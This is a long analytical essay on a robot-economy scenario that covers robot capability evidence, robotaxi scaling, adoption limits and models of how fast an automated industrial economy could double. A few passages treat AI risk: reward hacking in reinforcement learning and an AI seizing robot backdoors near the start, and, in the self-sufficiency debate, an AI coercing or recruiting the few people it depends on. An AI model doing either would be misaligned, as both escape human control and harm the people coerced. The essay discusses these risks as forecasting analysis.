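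The largest gap in Android Dreams is its treatment of misalignment, meaning AI with goals of its own, which gets only a few sentences near the end. The scenario opens with the line "The danger is never that robots disobey, but that they obey perfectly", and its conflicts are between countries, companies and citizens. Android Dreams argues that a superintelligence probably won't turn on people, because it will have learned from human data and from human ratings of its behaviour. It predicts that people will then find it in their interest to let the superintelligence make society's decisions.

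That reasoning covers only half of the training that Android Dreams describes. Imitation may well pass on human habits, but the robots surpass human speed through reinforcement learning, where they repeat whatever earns a reward, even if that means pushing dirt under a rug. The backdoors are also a risk. If Beijing could command millions of robots through one, an AI that discovered it might be able to do the same, though in the scenario only a government ever tries.

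### What robots could do in 2026

The scenario's first testable claim is that a robot controlled by AI would replace a human worker by 2026. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, reviewed the evidence in February for Epoch AI:

| Task | Success rate | Speed compared with a person | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking varied items in a warehouse | Over 99% | Close to human | Commercial use |
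| Folding napkins | 99.4% | 60% | Commercial use, with towels |
| Sorting packages | 95% | About 25% | Laboratory |
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 95% | About 20% for simple items | Laboratory |
| Folding jeans | 75% | 10% or less | Laboratory |
| Threading shoelaces | 83% | About 20% | Laboratory |
| Assembling flat-pack furniture | Fragments only | Not measured | Early research |

The napkin-folding robot belongs to Dyna, the author's former employer and the closest real counterpart to Waytek. It folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without human help. In a commercial laundry, Dyna's system folded over 200,000 towels for ten clients in three months, and 99 percent passed a quality check. Robotics and Automation News (2025) reported that Dyna's robots worked 16 hours a day at hotels, restaurants, laundromats and gyms. So something very like Waytek's first contract had happened before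 2026. A robot that costs $10 an hour and works at 60 percent of human speed would do an hour's worth of human work for about $17, less than the $20 a human worker costs.

Package sorting, Waytek's first job, improved sharply within months. In May 2026 the humanoid maker Figure began a livestream of three of its robots taking turns sorting packages. They passed 200 hours and about 249,560 packages with no remote operator, according to Noqta's *Figure AI's F.03 Humanoids Cross 200 Hours of Nonstop Package Sorting* (2026). That is one package every 2.9 seconds. OODA Loop's *Figure AI's Humanoid Robots Sort 88,000 Packages in 72 Hours* gives totals that imply about the same speed after three days, so the pace barely changed over the run. In a separate ten-hour contest, an intern beat a robot by only a few hundred packages, according to Particle.news' *Figure AI Says F.03 Humanoids Completed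 200‑Hour Sorting Run*. At the reported speeds each would have sorted around 13,000, so the robot's output relative to the intern's was well above Waytek's 80 percent.

Humanoid.guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream* notes that the run took place at Figure's headquarters in San Jose. A paying customer's packages might have been messier. Figure reported no hardware failures, but a working robot can still place a parcel with its barcode facing the wrong way. At 1,250 packages an hour, a 5 percent error rate means about 60 mistakes an hour, and a 0.1 percent rate means about one. The error rate determines whether one supervisor can watch twenty robots or only one.

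Factory work gives a longer record. Figure's previous model worked ten-hour shifts for 11 months at a car plant and loaded more than 90,000 parts, according to Sacra's *Figure's Deployment Data Flywheel*. If it worked only on weekdays, that was about 40 parts an hour. Figure redesigned the forearm and wrist electronics after they gave trouble. The plant has since taken 40 of the newer model, according to Sacra's *Figure AI*. A repeat order from the same site is better evidence of usefulness than a livestream, though 40 robots is a small fleet. EngineAI (2026) reports that one of its humanoids picks and delivers materials at an electronics plant in Suzhou, China.

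### Learning from video arrived early

In the scenario, video of people working becomes important from 2027, but only for humanoids. Waytek can't use it because its wheeled robots with simple grippers are too unlike a human body. In August 2026, Dyna Robotics (2026) announced DYNA-2, a model pre-trained on more than a million hours of first-person human video and no robot footage. It runs on stationary arms as well as humanoid prototypes and robot hands. The model learns to predict the next video frame and action, a design developers call a world-action model.

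Dyna found that performance rose steadily with more video. On high-precision manufacturing tasks, more pre-training alone raised the success rate from 20 percent to between 80 and 90 percent. In another test, 13 minutes of extra data were enough for a pair of robot hands to twist open a bottle cap. In *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*, topicqueue reports that JD, a Chinese company, also found no levelling-off, but JD tested only a tenfold range of data, compared with Dyna's thousandfold range.

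*Smooth Exponentials for Robotics* (Jang, 2026) describes a pyramid of robot training data. At the bottom are millions of hours of first-person video, followed by hundreds of thousands of hours from handheld grippers, tens of thousands of hours of teleoperation, and, at the top, a few hours of demonstrations on the particular robot. The roboticist Eric Jang used to think that home robots would need millions of hours of teleoperated data from customers' homes. Companies can share most of the data in the pyramid across different machines, so a new robot maker doesn't have to start without data.

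If Jang is right, the long middle of the scenario could be shorter than its author expected. Noumena's humanoids need video of each job before they can start it, but DYNA-2 passed quality checks 87 percent of the time at a customer's site without any training there, compared with 46 percent for its predecessor. Roughly one result in eight still failed. Dyna puts the model's task success at 99.9 percent in its real-world tests, but a completed task, such as a folded towel, can still fall short of the customer's quality standard.

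Less familiar work remains much harder. In September 2026, Figure tested its Helix 2.5 model on making beds, folding towels and tidying living rooms in 30 homes that were new to it. The model completed 56 percent of whole tasks, compared with 9 percent for a similar model without pre-training on human behaviour, according to Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes*. At that rate, a robot that tried to make one bed a day would fail about three times a week. Rivière and Denain think a large consumer market would open for a robot that cost around $20,000 and could clean and fold laundry with more than 90 percent reliability.

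LiberAI (2026) tested its robot on a wider range of jobs, using 60 tasks proposed by GPT-6 and running each ten times, without training the robot on demonstrations of them. The robot succeeded in 63.5 percent of trials that involved picking something up and putting it down, but in only 10.5 percent of the hardest group, which included long sequences of steps. Small changes in the surroundings can also reduce performance. In Le Fil Robotique's *Open-HumanWAM* (2026), a model pre-trained on 50,000 hours of human video scored 92 percent on a benchmark with tidy scenes and 69 percent when the scenes varied at random.

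LiberAI also compared the kinds of data that the scenario's later eras depend on. Pre-training on 10,000 hours of recordings from a sensor glove gave better results than pre-training on 2 million hours of human video from the web. LiberAI makes the glove, so it has an interest in that result. Still, 200 times as much video did not make up for the missing record of how the hands moved. OpenBrain's breakthrough in the early 2030s requires someone to solve that problem. If nobody does, companies will have to keep paying people to wear gloves and cameras, and general ability will arrive more slowly or cost more.

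Jang's forecast is nevertheless earlier than the scenario's, and it has robots entering homes at the beginning of the process instead of near the end. He expects the first two or three general-purpose home robots to go on sale in October 2027, with a dozen or more other companies quickly following. The robots will tidy a few objects and fold some laundry, and perhaps a few thousand enthusiasts will buy them. Jang thinks factories will wait for useful robots, while households will tolerate interesting ones that aren't very useful.

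## The slow path: decades between a working robot and a billion of them

Even if Jang is right and home robots go on sale in October 2027, a billion working robots could still be decades away. Once a prototype works, engineers have to make it reliable, regulators have to allow it near people, and somebody has to repair it. Suppliers have to expand, and buyers have to fit the machine into their work. Most people who expect a slow path accept that robots will keep improving but doubt that better AI can shorten all of these steps.

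### Hands, touch and falls

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, thinks nobody has even built a working prototype yet. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he argues that companies are training robots on the wrong data. They use video, which shows where hands move but doesn't record touch, which people also rely on. A hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, roughly 1,000 at each fingertip. In two films from a Swedish laboratory, a woman takes seven seconds to pick a match from a box and light it. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she takes four times as long, though she can still see the match and move her fingers.

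Supporters of learning from video point out that speech recognition, image labelling and language models all improved enormously once they learned from huge datasets. Brooks replies that engineers first converted the raw signals into a form that kept what mattered. Speech systems, for example, split sound into frequency bands using methods from telephone engineering. Nobody has a comparable way to record, store and replay touch. Brooks concludes that the first profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity are more than ten years away. Six months earlier, Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, had called it "a few-years-away problem", according to Scientific American.

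One reader suggested that robots could make up for a weak sense of touch with other sensors, such as infrared or ultrasound. Brooks had no objection, since his claim is that ordinary cameras alone won't be enough. Since then, Dyna's progress with video has counted against that claim, while LiberAI's results with sensor gloves have supported it.

Brooks has also been too dismissive of humanoid robots. In January 2026 he wrote that their makers had demonstrated no practical work, which is hard to reconcile with Figure's months of shifts at a car plant. He runs a company that sells wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investors' money.

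Walking poses a separate safety problem. A two-legged robot keeps its balance by driving its motors hard, and if it falls anyway, its metal legs can swing with great force. Mass grows with the cube of height, so a robot twice as tall as another of the same shape puts about eight times as much energy into the same movement. Brooks advises people to stay three metres away from a full-size walking robot, and he doesn't expect regulators to certify one for shared spaces until somebody invents a safer design. A reader who appeared to work for Agility Robotics replied that factories can fence robots off in the meantime, and that a 24-month plan for a robot that can leave the fence was conservative. Fences would work in a warehouse but not in a home. Wheels would remove much of the danger, but wheeled robots couldn't climb stairs.

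### Driverless taxis, from first ride to 4,000 cars

Driverless taxis have gone further through these steps than any other robot that works among the public. Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (2026), gives the early dates, and Waymo, Google's sister company, provides most of the later ones:

| Date | Milestone |
|---|---|
| 1987 | Brooks attends a talk showing a car that drives itself on a freeway near Munich |
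| 2007 | A US military contest in mock city streets makes the idea look practical |
| 2012 | Brooks rides in Google's prototype on a California highway |
| 2017 | Waymo starts carrying members of the public near Phoenix, with safety drivers |
| 2020 | Waymo opens rides with no driver to the general public there |
| May 2025 | Waymo has 1,500 cars |
| October 2026 | Waymo has 4,000 to 4,500 cars in 15 US metropolitan areas |

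Nine years after its first public rides and six years after it removed the driver, Waymo has about one car for every 60,000 on American roads, based on the latest figures in Herger (2026), *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*. More than half of Waymo's cars are in San Francisco and Los Angeles, and just over 50 are in Houston, according to a Bloomberg breakdown in Herger (2026), *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*.

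However, the fleet has recently doubled about once a year. If that continued, it would reach a million cars around 2034 and match the number of cars in the United States around 2042. Ridership grew even faster, from 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 in early 2026, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. Waymo aims to have 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later, according to a Semafor report cited in Stumpf's (2026) *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*. To meet the first target, Waymo would have to double its fleet in about ten weeks.

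So the example is better evidence of a long wait for a reliable product than of slow growth afterwards. Reliability took so long partly because developers had to put cars on the road to collect data for the next version of the software, a cycle that Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* describes. Robots that learn from human video may escape some of that delay, but they will still need to fail very rarely.

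### Regulators, helpers and suppliers

Regulators have kept reviewing driverless cars after approving them. In May 2026, floodwater washed a Waymo off a road in San Antonio. The company recalled its vehicles and said in October that it had fixed the problem, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026). In November, California barred Waymo from its freeways after three cars drove into a construction zone and, the next day, another tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic. Waymo then suspended paid freeway rides in every market, Sega's *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026) reports. Because Waymo's cars share their software, a regulator has reason to stop them all after mistakes like these, whereas police would stop only one car if a human driver made them.

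The cars also need people. Remote staff, some in the Philippines, send the cars advice in ambiguous situations, and gig workers earn about $20 for small jobs such as closing a door a passenger left open. A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 overwhelmed this system. Waymos stopped for two minutes or longer almost 1,600 times, and people had to remove about 60 of them manually, according to public records studied by Fast Company and summarised in GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли* (2026). Waymo said its cars had also crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals successfully.

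Such help is expensive, and Waymo doesn't yet make a profit. Its cars drive nearly half their California miles without a passenger, according to state data reported in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

Humanoids have many more moving parts than cars. If a billion of them each needed one repair a month, and a technician could make five repairs a day for 250 days a year, the world would need nearly 10 million robot technicians. Robots could eventually take over that work, but only after they became dexterous enough for repairs such as replacing an elbow motor.

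Companies' experiences differ most in supply. Waymo, which doesn't make cars, stopped taking finished Jaguars, had a parts supplier help it build 2,000 more in Arizona, and turned to a Chinese manufacturer for its next van. Tesla already makes cars by the million, and its registered autonomous vehicles in Texas rose from 42 in May 2026 to more than 1,500 in November, according to Texas Public Radio. Some of those may not have been carrying passengers, but the increase suggests how quickly a fleet can grow when the factories already exist. No humanoid maker has robot factories on the scale of Tesla's car factories.

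Tesla's growth also counts against the sceptics' judgement. In January, Brooks wrote that only Waymo and Amazon's Zoox mattered in the United States and that Tesla was not on a path to a real service. In 2018 he predicted that no driverless taxi service in a major US city would let passengers freely choose their pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. He later conceded that Waymo's service looked and felt like this about eight years before that date, though he objects that people still help the cars.

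Optimists have done worse on this subject. Brooks keeps a list of 20 predictions about self-driving that executives and others made by 2017. By his count, 18 had fallen due by the end of 2025 and none had come true. AI has repeatedly beaten slow forecasts of what software could do, but that record is weaker evidence of how soon machines will fill the streets.

### From access to everyday use

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who wrote *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. Their argument doesn't depend on AI progress slowing down. They divide the route from invention to impact into four stages, each with its own speed limit:

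1. Researchers develop a capability.
2. Companies turn it into a product.
3. Users learn what it is good for and change their habits.
4. Organisations and laws adapt, which often requires many people to act together.

*A Guide to Understanding AI as Normal Technology*, a follow-up to the original paper, warns against confusing access with use. Almost a year after OpenAI gave ChatGPT users "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent used one on any given day. Those models reached users instantly, with no delivery or installation. A robot has to be built, shipped and paid for before it goes through the same four stages.

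In slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan uses the electrification of factories as a precedent. Many early adopters replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the same layout. The big gains came decades later, after owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the floor around the flow of work.

Critics question whether such precedents apply. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* points out that when machines replaced muscle, people moved to work that used their brains, and no similar move is available if machines replace both. Adoption could also be faster. Factories had to reorganise and retrain their staff before electric motors were useful to them, but a robot could arrive already trained, since it could download any skill that a compatible robot had learned. Humanoid makers are counting on this, because a robot that fits into a human's place spares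 the buyer from redesigning the workplace.

But only robots nearly as capable as people have this advantage. A robot that often fails, as Figure's did in unfamiliar homes, still needs somebody to rearrange the work around it. The manufactured-worker argument is therefore a reason to expect fast adoption once robots are dexterous enough, but it gives little reason to expect that dexterity soon.

AI could also speed up robotics research. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think even AI that improves itself would remove the later limits, because many of them lie outside the technology. But they concede in a footnote that such self-improvement would make their whole thesis more likely to be wrong. *AI is Not Normal Technology* agrees with them that the effects may be gradual at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies.

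Research is probably the easiest step to shorten. An AI might design a thousand robot hands in a week and test them in simulation, but learning which ones last through five years of work is harder. A factory can run a thousand hands for a month and collect 83 years of combined use, yet that may not reveal a part that wears out in its fourth year. Faster research also would not by itself reopen California's freeways.

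### How many decades?

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered self-driving cars and delivery robots for years, expects 10 to 20 years to pass between a working humanoid prototype and 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable robots. If the prototype arrived just after 2035, the earliest date consistent with Brooks's estimate, the world would reach those numbers between about 2045 and 2055. Morgan Stanley's forecast of a billion humanoids by 2050 falls in the middle of that range, so it can be compatible with scepticism about today's robots.

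Lee's range is quite fast by the standard of driverless taxis. Going from a thousand robots to a billion in 20 years requires doubling the number every year, which is about how fast Waymo has grown recently. Reaching 100 million in ten years requires doubling it every seven months.

Brooks expects much slower change. He says technologies such as electrification and container shipping needed more than 50 years of large-scale deployment to reshape the economy, which would put a robot economy after 2085. His example of unusually rapid growth is SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, whose cumulative launches grew by 38 percent a year for eight years. If humanoid output grew at that rate from about 50,000 in 2026, manufacturers would have built a billion by about 2053. Output is now growing much faster than that, but from a very small base.

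### When could AI do without people?

A billion robots might still depend on human mechanics, miners and engineers. Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, debated when that dependence could end. Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, defines self-sufficient AI as AI systems and physical infrastructure that could keep growing their own population if every human died. That would require machines to do at least four kinds of work:

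- **Power:** run and repair power stations and grids, and build new ones.
- **Chips:** turn quartz into silicon and silicon into chips, and keep the chip factories running.
- **Mines and transport:** extract new materials and move them to where other machines need them.
- **Repair:** maintain the robots, the factories and the machines that make spare parts.

Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10 percent chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10 to 20 percent. Since he allows only 10 to 20 years for scaling up, he must expect developing a good enough robot and automating the last human tasks to take most of the 50 years.

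AI could become self-sufficient with far fewer than a billion robots. Cotra talks of millions of robot bodies, and Denain and Rivière estimate that factories could be making millions a year by the end of 2030 if demand surged. Under Cotra's assumptions, AI could become self-sufficient long before robots were common in homes.

Much of the disagreement is over whether AI or hardware is holding back today's humanoids. Cotra thinks AI is the main limit, so better software could make existing designs useful. Lee thinks the hardware also falls short, in its hands, energy use, durability and repair costs. A rough test is whether a person controlling the robot remotely can do a job well. If so, the hardware is good enough for that job and the AI is the limit. By that test, current hardware is good enough to fold towels. Brooks notes that operators can't feel much through the robot or control its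 fingers finely, so the robot's hardware and the control equipment still limit delicate work.

Lee and Cotra also disagree about how the last few tasks in a job will be done. Lee expects companies to automate 95 to 99 percent of a job with cheap specialised machines and hire a person for the rest. He says a simpler robot already costs less than a humanoid for most tasks. The remaining human tasks are scattered geographically, so a mine in Chile needs somebody in Chile. One percent of the work done by the world's roughly 3.5 billion workers would still occupy 35 million people, though an economy that served only AI could drop many of those jobs. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to learn the remaining tasks from the same broad training, as language models did with coding, conversation and essay writing.

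Lee's other worry is tacit knowledge, which is what workers know but have never written down. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on that knowledge before then, because chips are scarce and automating their production is profitable. She adds that AI might also recover the missing knowledge by trial and error. Her first reply is stronger for chip factories than for their thousands of obscure suppliers, where automation is less profitable.

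Finally, Cotra gives weight to a route that bypasses humanoids. A superintelligence might direct laboratory work that produces tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves. Lee considers this possible but thinks it could take decades to develop. Evidence from robot factories and taxi fleets can't show how long it would take, so someone who agreed with Lee about motors and mines could still share Cotra's ten-year forecast if they expected this route to be faster.

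A drop in AI's dependence on people might matter before that dependence ends. Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI population takes tens of millions of people, and she wants researchers to track the number as it falls. If AI needed only a few thousand people, it might be able to coerce or recruit them. Lee thinks an AI could direct a society of people wearing cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them, but that it would need tens of millions of people.

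Both would watch the quality of robot hands and the number of humanoids. Lee says a rapid rise in numbers, even of mediocre machines, would be a sign that he is wrong. Shipments are rising that fast now, but few of the robots go to factories or warehouses. Lee would also want to know how long the robots run between repairs and what each repair costs, which shipment counts don't measure.

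## Robots that build robots: how fast an automated economy could double

A robot factory today needs people to run it, and so do the mines, steelworks and power stations that supply it. This limits growth, because a country can't order twice as many workers the way it can order twice as many machine tools. If robots could do all of this work, the result could be an industrial explosion, in which each generation of factories builds a larger one and production keeps accelerating for as long as energy and materials allow.

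Fast growth in robot sales is different from robots building robots, because people still make the robots. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) distinguishes the two. It calculates that humanoids would have to increase by 73.5 percent a year, doubling about every 15 months, to match the human population by 2050. Ordinary factories could in principle achieve that rate. Robots could also take over their own production while people still greatly outnumbered them.

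### Three stages

In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they call a rough research note, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe three stages.

In the first, AI directs human workers. A labourer might wear a camera and a microphone so that an AI could watch the work and give advice, while other systems reorganise the whole factory. Davidson and Hadshar multiply three gains:

- **Better individual work:** about 2 times, if AI brings the average worker up to the level of the best.
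- **Better-run organisations:** about 3 times, on the same reasoning for firms.
- **More manual workers:** about 2 times, as people whose office jobs have gone to AI move into physical work.

The product is 12, rounded to about 10. This increase happens only once, because output stops rising when every worker and firm has caught up with the best.

The second factor looks too high. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, uses a much smaller one in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series of technical posts from 2026. In a typical manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile makes about 50 percent more than the average plant from the same inputs, and Binder thinks AI could close about a third of such gaps. That would make the factor about 1.2 and the whole first-stage gain less than fivefold. The gain from the third factor also depends on having enough machines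 for the extra workers. A workshop with one lathe per worker can't double its output by doubling its workforce unless it adds lathes or a night shift.

In the second stage, robots replace the workers. A network of factories would make parts for machines that make parts for other machines, and together they could reproduce the whole network, though no single robot would copy itself. Many of the first robots might be humanoids because existing equipment suits human bodies, but later factories could be designed for robots of other shapes.

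The third stage is nanotechnology, meaning very small machines that build things to order. Small objects are quicker to make than large ones, and small organisms multiply faster. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so Davidson and Hadshar think robot populations might eventually double in days or weeks. The comparison is loose because, unlike fruit flies, these machines would also have to make power stations and computer chips, or make the machines that do.

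### Two estimates of the first doubling

Davidson and Hadshar estimate the second stage's initial speed in two ways, assuming today's machinery and plenty of cheap AI to control it.

One way to estimate the doubling time is to calculate how long factories take to produce their own value. In 2022, US manufacturers held $5.4 trillion of physical capital and added $2.6 trillion of value to the materials they bought. (The note prints both figures in billions, which must be an error for trillions.) At that rate, they would take 2.1 years to add as much value as their capital is worth. If all that value were new factories, the stock would double in about two years, or in about 17 months if each new factory began helping to build others as soon as it was finished.

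The calculation ignores human labour, which makes up about half the cost of production, but it also ignores that automated factories could run day and night. Correcting for both leaves the estimate roughly unchanged. Davidson and Hadshar then assume that superhuman management would cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four, to a year or less. That assumption is a guess, and without it the doubling time stays near two years.

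The other way is to calculate how soon a robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot running around the clock would work three times as many hours, and if it were also twice as productive per hour as the average worker, it would do $240,000 worth of work a year. At a price of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

That is too optimistic, because the robot's price covers only a small part of the factory's cost. If a factory lasts ten years, each year's robots pay for a tenth of it. But if the number of robots doubled every year, each year's robots would have to pay for an entire new factory. Suppose $20,000 of the robot's price is for the factory. Doubling in a year would raise that part to $200,000 and the total to $280,000, which is more than the robot earns in a year. Its earnings would cover the cost of doubling about every 13 months.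 If the factory's share were $50,000, doubling would take about 19 months.

Davidson and Hadshar estimate one to two years, partly because building factories in a hurry costs more. They then reduce this to about a year, reasoning that perhaps half the cost of building a robot today is for human brainwork that AI could do cheaply. They give this method less weight than the first. They put the initial doubling time at around a year in their main text, but at "a few years" at the end of their appendix. They also note that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years with human workers.

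Robot production can grow before existing robots have earned back their cost. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that outside investors would put large sums into anything so profitable. Until the market was saturated, the speed of building robots would limit growth.

### If each doubling comes faster

If technology didn't change, the doubling time would stay the same. But if robots became half as expensive to make, the same factories could produce twice as many and the growth rate would double. Davidson and Hadshar collected estimates of how many times production must double before costs halve. The figure is about 3 for the economy as a whole, between 1 and 10 for chemicals, and 0.2 for computer chips. They expect it to be between 1 and 5 for robots.

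Suppose the figure is 3, the first doubling takes a year, and the world starts with 10 million machines:

| Doublings | Time per doubling | Time for the group | Machines at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 1 year | 3 years | 80 million |
| 4–6 | 6 months | 18 months | 640 million |
| 7–9 | 3 months | 9 months | 5 billion |
| 10–12 | 6½ weeks | 4½ months | 41 billion |
| 13–15 | 3 weeks | 2 months | 330 billion |
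| 16 and part of 17 | 11 days | 18 days | 1 trillion |

The total is about 5.9 years, compared with 16.6 years at a constant pace. It would be two years if costs halved after every doubling, and about nine if they halved after every five.

This acceleration can't continue for long. Each group of three doublings takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings would fit into six years, and the number of machines would become infinite. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) explains that growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero. For factories, that is the time from starting to build one factory to when that factory can start building another. If it never falls below three months, there can be at most four generations a year, no matter how many factories each generation builds.

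*The AI Industrial Explosion* uses a simple model to show how much growth slows when new capacity takes time to build. Machinery that would double every year if new capacity were usable immediately doubles about every 16 months with a six-month wait. If the machinery were 100 times as productive, it would double in under four days without the wait, but in about seven weeks with it. For growth to keep accelerating, the machines would have to shorten construction time.

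Even with such a limit, growth could be very fast. If the doubling time fell to six months and stayed there, going from 10 million machines to a trillion would take only about ten years.

### Growth rates from government statistics

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculates the doubling time from US government data on 402 industries. The data come from input-output tables, which show how much each industry buys from every other, such as how much electricity and ore goes into aluminium and how much aluminium goes into aircraft. Companion tables list the machines and buildings each industry holds. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and was right to within a couple of percentage points.

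Binder assumes that AI and robots replace every worker, but production methods otherwise stay as they were in 2017. He then asks how fast the economy could grow if it put all its output into expansion. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest possible growth. *Typical properties of optimal growth in the Von Neumann expanding model* describes this maximum as the largest growth factor at which the economy still produces enough of every good to supply the next round of production.

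Leaving out wear and building delays, total output *x* has to cover the goods that industries use up, *Ax*, and the new machines and buildings they need to grow at rate *g*, which is *gKx*. Rearranging *x = Ax + gKx* gives the simplest formula:

**g = 1/λ, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of (I − A)⁻¹K**

- **A** is a table of ingredients. Each entry is the amount of one good, in dollars, that an industry uses up to make a dollar of its own product.
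- **K** is a table of equipment. Each entry is the value of one kind of capital that an industry must own to make a dollar of its product every year.
- **I** is the identity matrix, which leaves a list of outputs unchanged. *I − A* therefore gives what remains after industries have supplied each other, and the exponent −1 reverses that step to give the total output needed to leave a certain amount over.
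- **λ** (lambda) is the number of years the economy would take to produce capital equal to what it already has, if its industries were in the best proportions for growth. An eigenvalue is the number by which a matrix multiplies a particular list without changing the proportions in it.

Imagine an economy that makes only machines and buildings, in that order, with A = [[0.1, 0.2], [0.2, 0.1]] and K = [[0.8, 0.4], [0.2, 0.6]]. The first column of K means that making a dollar's worth of machines each year takes 80 cents' worth of machines and 20 cents' worth of buildings. The largest eigenvalue is about 1.43, so *g* is about 0.70 a year. The best proportions are 24 units of machines to 17 of buildings:

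| | Machines | Buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Output per year | $24 billion | $17 billion |
| Used up in production | $5.8 billion | $6.5 billion |
| Left for expansion | $18.2 billion | $10.5 billion |
| Capital already in use | $26 billion | $15 billion |
| Left for expansion ÷ capital in use | 0.70 | 0.70 |

A quantity that grows continuously at a rate of 0.70 per year doubles in 0.69/0.70 years, or about one year. If a tenth of the capital wore out each year, *g* would fall to 0.60 and the doubling time would rise to 14 months. If people instead consumed half of the output that could be reinvested, *g* would be 0.35 and doubling would take two years.

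Binder also gets a doubling time of about one year for the real US economy, or under two years with construction delays. He gets 20 months if half of output is reinvested. Today's economy grows far more slowly mainly because people consume about four-fifths of what it makes, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. More factories would also be useless without workers to staff them.

*The AI Industrial Explosion* adds the complications one at a time. Each row below keeps the assumptions of the rows above it:

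| Added assumption | Doubling time, plants run as now | Doubling time, plants run day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computers cost money | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Mining and fuel need twice as much capital | 1.4 years | 1.0 year |
| Construction takes time | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

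With everything included, the doubling time is two to three years. The 20-month figure seems to leave out construction delays. Robot prices also matter more than Binder's article suggests. It predicts that even a tenfold increase would make no significant difference, but in the technical version, if plants run as they do now, making robots and computing ten times as expensive lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 years to 2.1.

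Even in the fastest-growing economy, robots would make up only 1.4 percent of output, compared with about 20 percent for construction, 17 percent for machinery and 0.5 percent for data centres. A $30,000 robot that replaced a $30-an-hour worker around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks. The economy couldn't double that quickly, though, because it would also have to double its steelworks, machine shops and power stations.

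The result isn't peculiar to the United States. Binder repeated the calculation for 18 rich countries, using coarser data and treating labour as free. Leaving out Britain and Ireland, whose figures he distrusts, the average doubling time was 1.3 years, and the slowest country, Germany, took 1.8. He found no reliable data for China, but in a reply to a reader he guessed that it could grow somewhat faster, because its industry uses more labour and less machinery.

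Changes in production methods could shorten the doubling time further. Factories without people wouldn't need offices, payroll departments or drivers' cabs. In an economy that doubles every year, building a machine to last 30 years would waste steel, so cheaper, flimsier ones would do. Older methods could also become worthwhile again if robots made labour cheap. A 1947 steel mill, for example, needed many more workers than a modern one but less machinery per ton. With all these changes, Binder's central estimate is a doubling time of four to eight months, though he is less sure of it. For example, his estimate of how far industries would switch from machinery to cheap labour relies on the effects of small wage changes, whereas here the cost of labour would fall by more than 90 percent.

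### Starting from today's economy

Full automation wouldn't immediately bring a one-year doubling time, because today's industries are in the wrong proportions. Machinery makes up about 1 percent of US output, but it would need to make up 17 percent for the economy to grow as fast as possible.

In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder models the shift to an automated economy across 71 sectors. An imaginary planner decides each year what to build, without letting living standards fall. Binder measures progress by energy output, since all production needs energy and power stations are slow to expand. With plants running day and night and no building delays, energy output first doubles in 2.4 years, then again in about 1.4 more. With half of output reinvested and an average delay of six months, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes another 2.3.

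In the round-the-clock version, the number of robots passes 20 million around year four and reaches the hundreds of millions by year eight. The early growth roughly matches what Denain and Rivière think factories could make after a sudden surge in demand, before robots contribute much to building robots.

The first years might look like an ordinary boom to the people living through them. Binder expects investors to bid against each other for machine tools and building crews, so the prices of physical goods would rise before they fell. Factories might hire more people for a while.

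The process could also start small. In a simpler version of the model, investors put a fixed share of national output into a fully automated sector, which reinvests everything it makes. If the share is 13 percent, roughly what the United States now invests in physical capital, total output doubles in about five years. If it is 0.1 percent, around $30 billion a year for the United States, doubling takes about twelve years. Investing 130 times less delays the doubling by only seven years because the automated sector itself doubles about once a year, which soon makes up for the smaller start.

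A real economy has no such planner, so companies would build too much of some things and too little of others, as they do now. The model also assumes that machines can do every job from the first day. On the other hand, industry would probably have shifted towards robots before then, which would shorten the transition.

### Tasks that machines can't do

Many economists expect much slower growth, mainly because of what they call weak links. If some tasks still need people, those tasks will limit output however cheap the others become. For example, a restaurant with a thousand free cooks and one human waiter can serve only as many meals as the waiter can carry.

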